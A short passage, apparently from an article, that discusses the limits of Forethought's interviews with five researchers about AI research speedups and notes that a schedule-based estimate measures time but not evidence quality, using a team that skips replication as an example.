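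The interviews covered research on AI capabilities, where researchers can often settle whether a change worked by running a benchmark. They didn't cover how long it would take to convince someone that a safety claim is true. Forethought also notes that the five researchers came from its professional networks and probably expect faster progress than the field as a whole.

Adding up a schedule has a different weakness, because it measures time but not the quality of the evidence. A team that skipped replication would finish in 28 days and could report a speedup of 5.7, but it would know less about whether the alarm works.
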